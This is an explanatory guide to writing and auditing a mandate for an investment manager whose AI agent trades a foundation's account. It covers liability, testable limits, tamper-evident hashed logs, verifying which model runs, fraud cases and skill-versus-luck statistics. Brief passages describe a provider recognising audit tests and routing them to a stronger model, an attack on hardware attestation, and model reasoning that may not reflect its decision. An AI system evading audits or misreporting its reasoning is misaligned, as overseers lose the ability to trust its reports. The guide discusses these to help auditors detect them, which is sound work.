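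The EU's AI Act probably adds little here. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In financial services, the list adopted in 2024 includes systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Portfolio management is not on the list, so those duties do not appear to apply to the foundation's AI agent.

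### Who answers for the AI agent's trades

The manager is responsible for the foundation's account. It holds the licence and accepted the mandate, and neither US nor EU law lets it pass its duties to software. If a defect in the provider's model causes a loss, the manager may have a claim against the provider, but the foundation has no contract with the provider and would normally seek compensation from the manager first. The foundation should read any clause that limits the manager's liability before it signs. If such a clause claims to remove rights that the client cannot waive, the SEC considers it hardly ever acceptable with retail clients and decides case by case with institutional clients.

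When private investors run AI agents through a broker, nobody occupies the manager's position. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting AI agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent's suggestion or lets it act is in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. The comparison works better for suggestions than for trades, since a friend who gives a tip does not usually place the order as well. But the customer writes the instructions and can require approval of each trade, so Robinhood can reasonably argue that the decision remains the customer's.

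In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to explain the agency's view. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers". Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that Daly acknowledged in February that it was unclear whether AI tools could count as investment advice and who would be responsible for the information they generate. A client who pays a licensed manager can avoid most of this uncertainty with one sentence in the contract that makes the manager responsible for the AI agent's trades, as it would be for an employee's.

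### Turning the foundation's aims into conditions

A condition in a mandate is testable if auditors with the same records would agree on whether the manager had met it. It needs a quantity, a source of data and a date or period. "Invest prudently and keep enough cash for our commitments" is a reasonable aim, but it specifies none of these, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether it was met.

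The foundation's mandate might contain the following conditions. The custodian in the table is the bank that holds the account's assets.

| Subject | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Shares make up 50% to 70% of the account, and no single company more than 5%. No borrowing or short sales. | The custodian's daily list of holdings |
| Cash | At least $500,000 sits in cash or US government bills that mature before the payment date. | Holdings, maturity dates and the foundation's payment notice |
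| Risk | Tracking error stays within 4% a year. If shares fell 35% and bonds 5%, the account would lose no more than 27%. | Monthly returns, and a calculation from current holdings |
| Costs | Trading and fund costs stay below 0.3% a year ($30,000). The manager buys the cheaper of two equivalent funds or records its reason. | Broker and fund statements |
| Affiliated products | The account buys nothing in which the manager, its owners or its staff have a stake, unless the foundation agrees in writing first. | Trades, compared with a signed list of interests |
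| Information | The AI agent uses published information and an agreed list of data services, and no confidential information about companies or other clients' orders. | The record of what the AI agent received |

Some of these need more definition than a table can hold. The share limit, for example, has to account for market movements. Suppose the account holds $7 million of shares and $3 million of bonds, and shares then rise by 10%. Shares now make up 72% of a $10.7 million account without any trades. A strict 70% limit would force the manager to sell $210,000 of shares immediately. The mandate could instead forbid purchases that take shares above 70% and allow ten business days to correct a breach caused by the market.

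The limit on tracking error needs a formula. One option is the standard deviation of the last 36 monthly excess returns, multiplied by √12 to annualize it. Chance affects this measurement too. If monthly excess returns are independent and follow a bell curve, an account whose true tracking error is exactly 4% will have a measured figure above 4% nearly half the time. The foundation could ask for an explanation when the figure is above 4% and declare a breach only when it is above 5%. It would then wrongly find this account in breach about 2% of the time.

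A reserve can also reduce the manager's performance fee. If government bills yield 3% and the benchmark returns 6%, a $500,000 reserve lags the benchmark by $15,000 a year and may cost the manager $3,000 in performance fees. The simplest remedy is to calculate the performance fee on only the other $9.5 million, so the manager has no reason to keep the reserve small.

The size of a reserve depends on facts that someone has to enter correctly. In one of the cases that Kurz and colleagues constructed, a retired client spends €60,000 a year, receives a pension of €24,000 and owes a separate €60,000 within three years. The client needs a reserve of 3 × (60,000 − 24,000) + 60,000 = €168,000. A questionnaire in the client's file gives monthly spending as €3,000 instead of €5,000, which would reduce the reserve to €96,000. Software would calculate correctly from either figure, so the mandate should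 name the document that governs each figure, such as, for a foundation, a payment notice signed by its treasurer.

Whether a reserve is sufficient also depends on currency and date. Kurz and colleagues give the example of a client with €1.2 million in liquid assets who owes 1.4 million Swiss francs. At the exchange rate of 14 January 2015, the debt cost about €1,166,000, which the client could cover. A day later it cost about €1,362,000, leaving the client almost €162,000 short. If the foundation's payment were in francs, a reserve could pass the test in the morning and fail it by evening, so the condition would have to require that the reserve be held in francs or hedged.

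### What has to remain a judgement

No formula can determine whether the AI agent's research was careful, whether a particular risk was worth taking, or whether the mandate suits the foundation. The SEC deliberately leaves room for judgement by requiring a "reasonable belief" that advice is in the client's best interest.

The mandate should label such a standard as a judgement and fix the procedure for making it, rather than replace it with a count. If the foundation demanded ten research notes a month, for instance, an AI agent could write them in a minute without doing any research. The mandate can name a reviewer who has investment experience and no stake in the manager's revenue, and list the evidence the reviewer will see, such as dated research files and the prices at the time of the trade. The reviewer should give an opinion on a sample of decisions before seeing how they turned out,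 because an unlucky trade looks careless in hindsight.

### When information is missing

An AI agent that lacks a fact may fill the gap with an assumption, and the resulting trade will look as well-founded as any other. Kurz and colleagues prove a limit on what any system can do about this. Suppose two clients' circumstances differ enough that no portfolio is best for both, but the system receives the same information about each. A rule that uses only that information will treat them identically, so it can guarantee the best portfolio for at most one of them. Even a more capable model has to ask for more information or wait for it, because the input doesn't distinguish the two clients.

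They illustrate this with an entrepreneur who has €4 million to invest and may soon have to pay either €0.2 million or €1.8 million. One portfolio keeps €1.2 million liquid and is the best choice if the smaller payment is due. If the larger payment is due, only a portfolio with €2 million in liquid assets will do. That portfolio would cover either payment, but under their rule the system still withholds its recommendation until someone establishes the amount.

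Their rule also sorts missing facts by importance. If a fact required by law or the mandate is missing, the system withholds its recommendation. It asks about other missing facts only if an answer could change the choice by more than an agreed amount, and if they are still missing, it notes the gap and proceeds. Testing facts one at a time can miss their combined effect. In one of their constructed examples, two missing facts together changed the choice, though neither would have done so alone.

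The rule needs adapting for an account that is already invested. When an adviser withholds a recommendation, the client's money stays where it is and the client knows that a decision is outstanding. If the foundation's AI agent stops trading, the account still holds at least half its money in shares under the limits above, and prices keep moving, so a rule to stop when unsure could leave a breach in place for days.

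The mandate should therefore say what the AI agent may still do when a necessary fact is missing, out of date or contradicted by another record. Necessary facts could include the payment's amount, date and currency, the current holdings, recent prices and the list of affiliated products. If there is a problem with any of these, the agent stops making new investments, alerts a named person and makes only trades that raise cash or correct a breach. If the agent gets no answer within two business days, a human manager takes over. The agent must never treat a blank field as zero. Approval for a trade lapses if a relevant fact changes before the order goes out, as it does in the system Kurz and colleagues designed.

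### How a mandate changes in translation

Once the foundation has a good mandate, the manager still has to turn it into instructions for the AI agent. The October 2026 study by Kurz and colleagues is mainly about this step. It uses four made-up mandates, for a client who has sold a business, a retiree living off savings, a client with a debt in a foreign currency and a client whose wealth is concentrated in a few holdings. Each client appears before and after a correction to what they owe, which gives the study's eight decisions. For each decision, the software picks either one of three portfolios and one of three levels of service, or a reference service that holds cash.

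The software first removes every option that breaks a legal or mandate limit, or that leaves the client or the manager worse off than under the reference service. It then chooses the option with the highest value of

λ·V_C + (1 − λ)·V_W,

where V_C is the option's value to the client, V_W is its value to the manager, and λ is the weight on the client. They then damaged the instructions in several ways and let the software follow them faithfully.

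Leaving out what the clients owed caused the two liquidity breaches described earlier. Leaving out the manager's staff costs and available supervision hours led to two choices that the manager didn't have the staff to supervise. Changing the client's weight to 0.35 altered four of the eight choices, but all four still satisfied every limit, so an auditor who checked only the limits would have passed them. To find the changed weight, the auditor has to compare the instructions with the mandate.

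Even the correct weights were less favourable to the client than they looked:

| Client | Weight on client | Client euros that one manager euro outweighs | Client gives up | Manager gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sale | 0.95 | 0.53 | €0 | €0 |
| Retirement | 0.90 | 1.11 | €1,190 | €3,062 |
| Foreign-currency debt | 0.85 | 1.76 | €2,264 | €10,381 |
| Concentrated holdings | 0.98 | 0.20 | €1,178 | €6,656 |

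The figures in the middle column follow from the units. The study measures the client's value in tenths of the client's initial wealth and the manager's in hundredths, so a euro changes the manager's score ten times as much as the client's. One manager euro therefore counts for 10(1 − λ)/λ client euros. Even at a client weight of 0.85, the software would give up €1.70 of the client's money to gain €1 for the manager. An auditor who finds a weight in the instructions should ask for the units before concluding that it protects the client.

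Kurz and colleagues also suggest a way to trace an error to its origin. The auditor runs the same decision rule on the complete facts, then on what the client disclosed, then on what the manager passed to the software, and compares the results with what the software chose. Each drop in value from one result to the next is attributed to the step between them. In the damaged cases above, none of the loss arose in the last step, because the software followed its instructions exactly. The method works well here because the decision rule is a known formula. A learned model that trades shares has no such formula to rerun, but the auditor can still read and compare the three sets of facts.

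Following the mandate did not guarantee a good result. When the study replaced its forecasts with the actual exchange rates and bond yields of 2022, the clients were €77,967 worse off on average than if they had held cash, while the manager earned €8,816 more. Five-year yields rose by about 2.9 percentage points, but the study's worst scenario had allowed for a rise of only 1.5, so the mandate's stress scenarios deserve as much scrutiny as its limits.

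The study also tested language models making the decisions. With each of three wordings of the same instructions, the models produced the required result in all 32 cases, which suggests that complete content matters more than phrasing. Reading facts from longer documents was harder. In the first version of that test, an ordinary program got 42 of 42 cases right, a single AI agent got 30, and a group of AI agents got 22. Most failures occurred because agents kept misusing a calculator until its allowance ran out. After a redesign, all three scored 42, but on the same cases that had guided the redesign. In both versions, separate software checked each recommendation before release and blocked the one invalid recommendation that an AI agent tried to issue. The foundation's manager could likewise have ordinary software test every order against the mandate's numerical limits.

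These findings rest on limited evidence. The mandates, fees, service levels and weights are all invented. The two versions of each client give the same euro differences, so the six cases in which the client loses out contain only three distinct results. The paper appeared in the journal of the Swissi Institute for AI, where Kurz and two of his co-authors work, and the authors restrict access to the code and records. The mechanisms are easy to verify by hand because most are arithmetic, but the amounts are only illustrative.

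### What tight limits cost

A limit blocks trades according to their size or type, so it stops good ones along with bad ones. Suppose the AI agent has a 60% chance of being right when it moves $1 million between bonds and shares, and each move gains or loses $100,000 against the benchmark. The expected gain is $20,000 per move. If the foundation narrows the range for shares from 50–70% to 55–65%, the agent can move at most $500,000 away from the benchmark, and the expected gain falls to $10,000.

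The foundation may suspect that the AI agent is faulty. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it is right only 40% of the time, the wider range still has the higher expected gain, at $16,000 per move against $8,000. The narrower range limits how much the foundation could lose before anyone noticed a fault. Five wrong moves in a row would lose $500,000 under the wide range and $250,000 under the narrow one. Faster checks would also reduce this loss, so they can partly replace tight limits.

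Too tight a limit on tracking error makes the manager's fee hard to justify. With an information ratio of 0.5, a tracking error of 4% implies the 2% expected excess return that the manager claims. If the foundation cut the limit to 1%, the same skill would add at most 0.5%, or $50,000 a year. The fixed fee alone would use up all of that, so the foundation would do better to buy the benchmark.

Holding the $500,000 cash reserve in bills for 18 months also costs about $22,500 in expected return if bills yield three percentage points less than the benchmark. Starting the reserve six months before the payment would cut this to $7,500, but if share prices fell during the first year, the manager might then have to sell shares at low prices. The trustees have to choose between the two schedules.

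Some limits protect the manager at the client's expense. In another example from Kurz and colleagues, a rule that preserves the manager's usual income removes the client's best option before the software compares the options. The software then picks the best remaining option for the client, so a report that covers only the final choice shows no sacrifice, although the client has lost a quarter of the available value. For each limit in the mandate, the foundation should ask who wanted it and which options it removes.

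A limit does the least harm when there is a good substitute for what it forbids. The foundation loses almost nothing by banning investment in companies in which the manager's owners hold a stake, because thousands of other companies remain, so that ban can be absolute. But no other trade has the same effect as moving between shares and bonds. The foundation could therefore let the manager exceed the range for shares if a named person at the foundation approves the trade in advance, with a cap on the number of exceptions each year.

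## Keeping records the manager cannot alter

Nearly every condition in the foundation's mandate refers to a record, such as a list of holdings or the price at the time of a trade. If the manager can change the record, it can hide a breach. The law requires advisers to keep books and records, but a manager willing to cheat a client may also be willing to falsify its files. The foundation needs records from parties who gain nothing by helping the manager, and a way to detect changes to the records that only the manager holds.

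### Who holds the assets

Bernard Madoff's firm in New York claimed to trade for its clients, held their assets and sent them their statements, but the trades did not exist. In its complaint against Madoff's lieutenant Frank DiPascali, the SEC describes an invented investment strategy and millions of pages of false confirmations and statements every year. The complaint puts investors' losses at more than $64 billion, much of which was profit that Madoff had made up.

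The Depository Trust Company, the central depository for US securities firms, held a record that would have exposed Madoff. A statement for one fund that invested through him showed $2.5 billion of large US companies' shares on 31 January 2005. His account at the depository held less than $18 million of such shares, under 1% of that amount, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. Benefits Canada reports that Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the depository in 2006 and was astonished when they overlooked it. After the scheme collapsed in 2008, the SEC took a few days and one phone call to confirm that he had placed no trades with investors' money.

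Clients also had false assurance from an accountant. The SEC alleged that David Friehling and his firm falsely claimed to be independent and to have audited Madoff's firm every year from 1991 to 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* recounts a 1992 complaint about an investment company that the SEC suspected of running a Ponzi scheme, in which new investors' money pays the returns of earlier ones. The company placed all its investments through Madoff and claimed years of returns without a loss. Returns that steady are suspicious, but only a record of holdings from outside the firm could show whether the assets existed.

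In December 2009 the SEC tightened its rules for advisers that have custody of client assets. Such an adviser must generally undergo a surprise examination by an independent accountant once a year, and extra requirements apply if the custodian is not independent of the adviser. The adviser must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the custodian sends statements directly to each client every quarter, according to the SEC's guide to the rule.

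The foundation can go further by opening the account in its own name at a bank with no ownership link to the manager. The manager should have authority to trade but not to withdraw money. The foundation should also download the custodian's statements itself, because the manager could alter a copy before emailing it.

### Prices, orders and allocations

A custodian can confirm that the account holds a bond without knowing what the bond is worth. Anyone can look up the closing price of a share that trades all day, but some bonds go weeks without a trade, and the custodian may simply print the price the manager supplies. Suppose $500,000 of the foundation's money is in such bonds and the manager values them 10% too high. The account appears to have earned an extra $50,000, and if it is already ahead of the benchmark, the manager collects another $10,000 in performance fees. The foundation should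 ask who supplied each price and have an independent pricing service value anything that rarely trades. The auditor can later compare those values with the prices at which the bonds sold.

For each trade, the auditor needs the time of the decision, the time the order reached the broker, and the time and price of each fill (a completed purchase or sale, which may cover only part of the order). Suppose the AI agent decides at 10:00 to buy 10,000 shares at $50, but the broker receives the order at 10:40 and fills it at $50.60. The delay cost the foundation $6,000. A technical fault may have caused it, or somebody may have bought shares for another account first. The manager can alter its own timestamps, so the times should come from the broker wherever possible.

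A manager with several clients often buys for all of them in one order and divides the shares afterwards. If it waits until the end of the day, it can see which trades have made money and give those to a favoured account. Each trade is genuine and the custodian's records are correct, so neither of the earlier checks would detect this.

The pattern across many trades can still reveal that the manager is favoring one account. Suppose the manager makes 40 trades of equal size, of which 20 gain $5,000 each by the close and 20 lose $5,000 each. It assigns 20 trades to the foundation and 20 to an account owned by the manager's owners. The owners' account receives 16 of the profitable trades. The owners gain $60,000 and the foundation loses $60,000, although the trades as a whole broke even.

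If the manager had divided the trades without regard to their outcome, every division into two sets of 20 would be equally likely. The owners' account gets 16 or more of the profitable trades in about 24.8 million of the roughly 137.8 billion possible divisions, or about 1 in 5,600. This is the chance of seeing such a pattern under honest allocation, not the chance that the manager is honest, but it makes luck a poor explanation.

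The auditor should choose the accounts to compare before looking at the results. An auditor who searched 100 accounts for the luckiest would find one this lucky nearly 2% of the time, even if every manager were honest. The accounts must also have been eligible for the same trades. If the owners' account buys only technology shares and the foundation's buys mostly bonds, the difference in their results may come from their mandates.

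Preventing unfair allocation of trades is easier than proving it afterward. The manager can send the broker the allocation with the order, before anyone knows the outcome, and give every account the same average price. If the foundation is due 10% of an order for 20,000 shares and only 5,000 trade, it receives 500. With an AI agent, ordinary software can apply this rule to every order, and any departure then needs a written reason.

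### What an AI agent adds to the file

The records described so far would be enough for a human manager, but they show only what the account bought, not what produced the decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for the chain of records from the source data, through retrieval and the model's recommendation, to the action and its effect. The chain includes an entry for each handoff between agents.

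For the foundation's account, the log needs at least the following:

| Record | What to save | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version name and settings, and the date of any change | The provider |
| Instructions | The full text, including facts about the client such as the $500,000 payment | The provider, for as long as it stores requests |
| Retrieved data | The documents and prices that the AI agent read, as they stood at the time | The data service, if it keeps old versions |
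| Tool calls | Each request to other software, and the reply | The broker, for orders only |
| Human approvals and overrides | Who decided, when, what they had in front of them and what they changed | Usually nobody |

These records let an auditor trace a bad trade to its source. If the AI agent moves cash reserved for a payment into shares a month before it is due, the log shows whether the instructions left out the payment, a data service returned the wrong date, or the model erred despite correct inputs. The log should also keep any reasoning the model writes out, though that text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

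The auditor can't always recreate a decision by running the model again. A language model's output is usually partly random, and the provider may have withdrawn the version used at the time. The log therefore has to contain the original output as well as the inputs.

A log can also be accurate but incomplete, so the auditor matches it against the broker's records. If the broker received 412 orders and the log contains 405, the other seven were placed some other way, perhaps by an employee over the phone. Approvals and overrides are harder to check because there is rarely an outside copy, so staff should enter them in the log before the order can go out.

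### How a hash fixes a log in time

Much of this log reveals the manager's secret method, so the manager will not want to send it to the foundation every evening. But a manager who keeps the log could rewrite it after a bad quarter. If the manager instead sends the foundation a cryptographic hash of the log each evening, the method stays secret and the foundation can detect later changes when it checks the log against the hash.

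A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash or to work backwards from the hash to the file.

At the end of day t, the manager computes

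h(t) = H(h(t−1), r(t), L(t)),

where H is the hash function, L(t) is the day's log, r(t) is a long random number and h(t−1) is the previous day's hash. It sends h(t) to the foundation and the auditor and keeps the log and the random number. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a recipient who knew that the log contained one of a thousand possible orders could hash all thousand and look for a match.

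Six months later, the auditor reads the log under a duty of confidentiality, so the foundation never sees the method. The auditor then repeats the calculation, and if the result matches the hash from that day, the log has not changed since. Each hash depends on the one before, so a change to Monday's log also changes the hash for every later day. To prove one entry without revealing the whole day's log, the manager can hash the entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. For a day with about 1,000 entries, the auditor then needs only that entry and ten other hashes.

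Computing the hashes costs almost nothing, but storage costs more because the manager has to keep everything the AI agent read. The recipients must keep their copies of the hashes, and at least one recipient must be independent of the manager.

A hash can't show that an entry was true when the manager wrote it. Madoff could have hashed his invented statements every evening, and the hashes would still have matched years later. A manager could also prepare one log that predicts a rise and another that predicts a fall, send hashes of both, and later reveal whichever was right. The contract should therefore allow only one hash per day and require the manager to open any day's log that the auditor picks. It should treat a lost log as a failed audit, since a hash can't restore the file. The manager can also leave an encrypted backup with a third party.

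### Is this the model that trades?

A provider can save money by substituting a weaker model, so the auditor may spend weeks testing one model while another trades the account. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) point out in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that the customer may not notice the substitution because any model's outputs vary so much. In the test results they use, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run.

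Paying for success doesn't always remove the provider's temptation to use a weaker model. Suppose the customer pays a fixed amount for the first success and then leaves. The provider needs an average of 1.6 attempts with Opus, costing about 44 in the units of those results, or two with Sonnet, costing about 16. The payment is the same either way, so the provider keeps more of it by using Sonnet, the weaker model.

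**Pinned versions.** Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of a general name that switches to each new release. This costs almost nothing and prevents accidental changes. The request log then shows which version the manager requested, but the foundation must trust the provider to supply that version. When the provider retires a version, the auditor has to repeat the tests on its replacement. If the manager runs an openly available model on its own computers, the auditor can hash the parameter file to prove that it is the approved one, but must still find out whether the trading system loads that file.

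An auditor can send the service tasks with known answers and see whether it performs like the advertised model. Using the success rates above, the auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, after each success and by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28, after each failure. If the service really runs Opus, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues, so the auditor can stop as soon as the score reaches 20. If the service runs Sonnet, this takes about 120 tasks on average. Velasevic and colleagues find that when the customer may leave at any time, the cheapest contract that still motivates the provider takes the form of a running test of this kind.

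Partial substitution is much harder to find. If the provider replaces Opus in only one request out of ten, the success rate falls from 61% to 59.9%. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the substitution would need about 21,000 tasks. At ten cents a task, it would cost $2,100, compared with $12 for the test of full substitution. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word is usually more sensitive, but not every provider reveals them. The auditor also needs a reliable reference, such as its own copy of the model, and must make sure that the provider can't recognise the test. Otherwise, the provider could send the test tasks to the good model and the foundation's trades to the cheap one.

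Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved system. This process, called attestation, proves that the approved software was running on a genuine chip, provided that the software also checks the model's parameters when it loads them.

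In 2025, using this feature on graphics chips typically slowed language models by less than a tenth. Setting up the system and persuading the provider to offer it are likely to be bigger obstacles. The foundation must also trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server to steal the keys that make such signatures believable.

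A manager could also run the approved model in secure hardware but place trades by some other method. To prevent this, the sealed program should sign each order with a key that exists only inside it. The auditor can then look for orders at the broker that lack a valid signature.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let one party prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, which works like the hash of a log. For each output, it produces a proof that the committed parameters and the given input lead to that output. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the parameters or trusting the provider or its hardware. The auditor must still trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, and someone has to confirm that the committed parameters belong to the model the auditor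 tested.

The drawback is that the proofs take a long time to make. Systems published in 2025 needed on the order of minutes for each token from a model with several billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are probably much bigger. At two minutes per token, a decision that took 1,000 tokens would need about 33 hours of proving. That is too slow to do before each trade, but the auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of decisions afterwards. If another model had made 10% of the decisions, a sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. An auditor allowed to hold a copy of the model can instead rerun the sampled decisions, as long as the log contains the random choices made in the original run. This takes far less computation than making proofs.

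For a $10 million account, pinned versions and occasional statistical tests are probably proportionate. Secure hardware makes more sense for a manager that can spread the cost over many clients. None of these methods shows that the computation serves the client, since the verified model could still be following instructions that favour the manager's owners.

### AXA Rosenberg and the missing risk

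AXA Rosenberg was a US manager whose computer model chose investments largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, weighed those risks against expected returns. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, but two programmers linked it to the optimiser incorrectly. Some components reported figures in decimals and others in percentages, and the optimiser did not convert them to the same scale, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011).

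Suppose a portfolio has a risk of 4% from individual companies and an independent risk of 3% from their industries. The total is √(4² + 3²) = 5%. If the industry figure is entered as 0.03 instead of 3, the total becomes √(4² + 0.03²), or almost exactly 4%. The calculation then omits nearly all the industry risk, so nothing in it leads the optimiser to limit that risk.

Clients complained that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries. In June 2009, an employee found the error in the firm's risk model while comparing it with a new version. He wanted to fix it at once, but Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet. The firm went on telling clients that market volatility was to blame. In October, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes, although the firm had by then corrected the error in its US portfolios.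 Clients did not learn of the error until 15 April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived.

The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and caused losses of about $217 million. In 2011 the firm agreed to repay clients that amount and pay a $25 million penalty, and Rosenberg agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the securities industry (SEC, 2011). He neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to study its controls. The SEC (2012) describes these cases as the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

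Hashes alone would not have revealed the original error, because the faulty code was the code the firm had put into use and would have matched its hash every day. An independent test with a known answer could have caught it. For instance, a tester could give the optimiser two portfolios that differ only in their industry risk and check that it treats the more concentrated one as riskier. The firm ran simulations before the launch, but nobody independently checked the programmers' work.

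A log of code changes outside the firm's control would have helped expose the concealment. When the firm corrected the code in September 2009, the code's hash would have changed, and an auditor could have run both versions on the same portfolio to see how the results differed. The firm's investment committee approved the change, but some members didn't know it corrected an error.

### Two Sigma and the altered parameters

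The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, who built models for the New York investment firm Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 models after they were approved. Between November 2021 and August 2023, he allegedly made these changes and told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts when they largely copied those of other models. As a result, Two Sigma traded different amounts than its strategies called for, which cost certain clients at least $165 million.

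Prosecutors say Wu wanted to raise his pay, which reached $23 million for 2022, according to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*. They announced criminal charges in September 2025, on the same day the SEC filed its complaint, and described him as a fugitive. In an earlier court filing, Wu denied responsibility for the losses and blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls".

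The SEC had already found fault with those controls. In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. It had voluntarily repaid the $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The SEC (2025) reports that employees had identified weaknesses in the models by March 2019 but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Mint reports that many employees had unrestricted access to a database that stored parameters for some of the models.

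Comparing hashes daily would probably have revealed these changes almost immediately. The firm could have hashed each model's parameters on approval, stored the hashes where the model's developer could not change them, and compared them each morning with hashes of the parameters in use. The first alteration would have produced a mismatch in November 2021, about 21 months before the alleged scheme ended. Comparing the models' forecasts with one another could also have shown that supposedly unique models had become near copies.

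Wu claimed that researchers at the firm commonly changed their models without approval. If he was right, the comparison would have produced so many alerts that staff might have learned to ignore them. The firm would first have had to require approval for every change, so that a mismatch meant something was wrong.

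## Telling skill from luck in returns

Suppose the foundation's custodian confirms every holding, an independent service supplies the prices, and the account has beaten its benchmark by an average of 2% a year for five years. The manager has earned the returns it claimed, but a manager with no skill and the same tracking error would do at least as well over five years about 13% of the time, without manipulating anything.

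### How long it takes to detect skill

A yearly excess return is the manager's true average plus luck, and the luck partly cancels out over the years. If the years are independent, the average of T yearly excess returns has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of TE/√T, where TE is the tracking error. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

t = average excess return / (TE / √T) = information ratio × √T.

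Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2, which a manager without skill would exceed about 2% of the time. The t-statistic equals the information ratio times the square root of the number of years, so the foundation's manager, with a ratio of 0.5, would need 16 years to reach 2. After five years t is 1.1, and the true average could plausibly be between −1.5% and 5.5%.

Even 16 years might not be enough, because a manager with this skill can be unlucky. Half of such managers would still have a t-statistic below 2 after 16 years, and it would take 32 years to reduce that share to a fifth. If the foundation initially considered this skill and no skill equally likely, five years at exactly 2% would raise the probability of skill to 65%, which is about as much as the employer in the gold mine learned from a single $2,000 find.

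Fees lengthen the time needed to tell skill from luck. The fixed 0.5% fee and the manager's share of gains in good years together take about 1.1% a year on average. The foundation can then expect to keep a gain of roughly 0.9% a year, with a tracking error of about 3.5%. It would take more than 50 years for the t-statistic of that gain to reach 2.

The formula assumes that skill and tracking error stay constant, but few managers keep the same staff and methods for 16 years, let alone the same language model. It also assumes that one year's luck doesn't affect the next year's, that returns roughly follow a bell curve, and that the foundation didn't pick this manager because of the record it is now testing.

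More frequent data do not shorten the wait. In monthly terms, the average excess return is 2/12 = 0.17% and the standard deviation is 4/√12 = 1.15%. The ratio of the two is 0.144, so t reaches 2 after 192 months, which is 16 years again. The average return over five years depends essentially on where the account and the benchmark started and finished, and looking more often in between doesn't change that. Risk is different, because each day's movement is a new measurement of how much the account fluctuates:

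| Data over five years | Standard error of the average yearly excess return | Standard error of the tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly returns | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 60 monthly returns | 1.8% | 0.37% |
| 1,260 daily returns | 1.8% | 0.08% |

Extreme daily returns are more common in practice than a bell curve implies, so the last figure is too optimistic, but the improvement is still large.

An account may also beat its benchmark because it takes more risk, not because its manager has skill. If the AI agent always holds 70% shares, and shares beat bonds by five percentage points a year, the account beats the 60/40 benchmark by half a percentage point a year without any research. Researchers remove the effect of such exposures by regressing the account's returns on those of the market and of common investment styles, such as buying small companies or recent winners, and call the remainder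 alpha. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, estimated alpha for 91 simulated runs of AI agents, each with about a year of daily returns. The typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so an agent needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck.

### The best of many trials

A manager rarely shows a client the first strategy it tried. Suppose it tests 100 strategies, none with any skill, on the same five years of returns. Each measured information ratio has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the best of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The best strategy would show an information ratio of about 1.1, more than twice what the foundation's manager claims. With a tracking error of 4%, luck alone would produce an excess return of about 4.5% a year.

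The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for this. A Sharpe ratio is an information ratio with cash as the benchmark, and the correction works for both. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) gives it as

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + (γ₄ − 1)·SR²/4) ),

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

SR is the measured ratio per period, T is now the number of periods, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ describe how lopsided the returns are and how often extreme ones occur (0 and 3 for a bell curve). N is the number of trials, V is the variance of their ratios, and γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718 are constants. SR₀ is the ratio that the best of N trials without skill would reach on average, so a strategy has to beat SR₀ rather than zero. A result near 1 makes a lucky search an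 unlikely explanation, but it is not the probability that the manager has skill.

Suppose the manager presents a simulated five-year record with an information ratio of 1.2. If monthly returns follow a bell curve and the trials differ only by luck, the formula gives these results:

| Trials | Yearly ratio expected from the luckiest | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
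| 100 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 0.28 |

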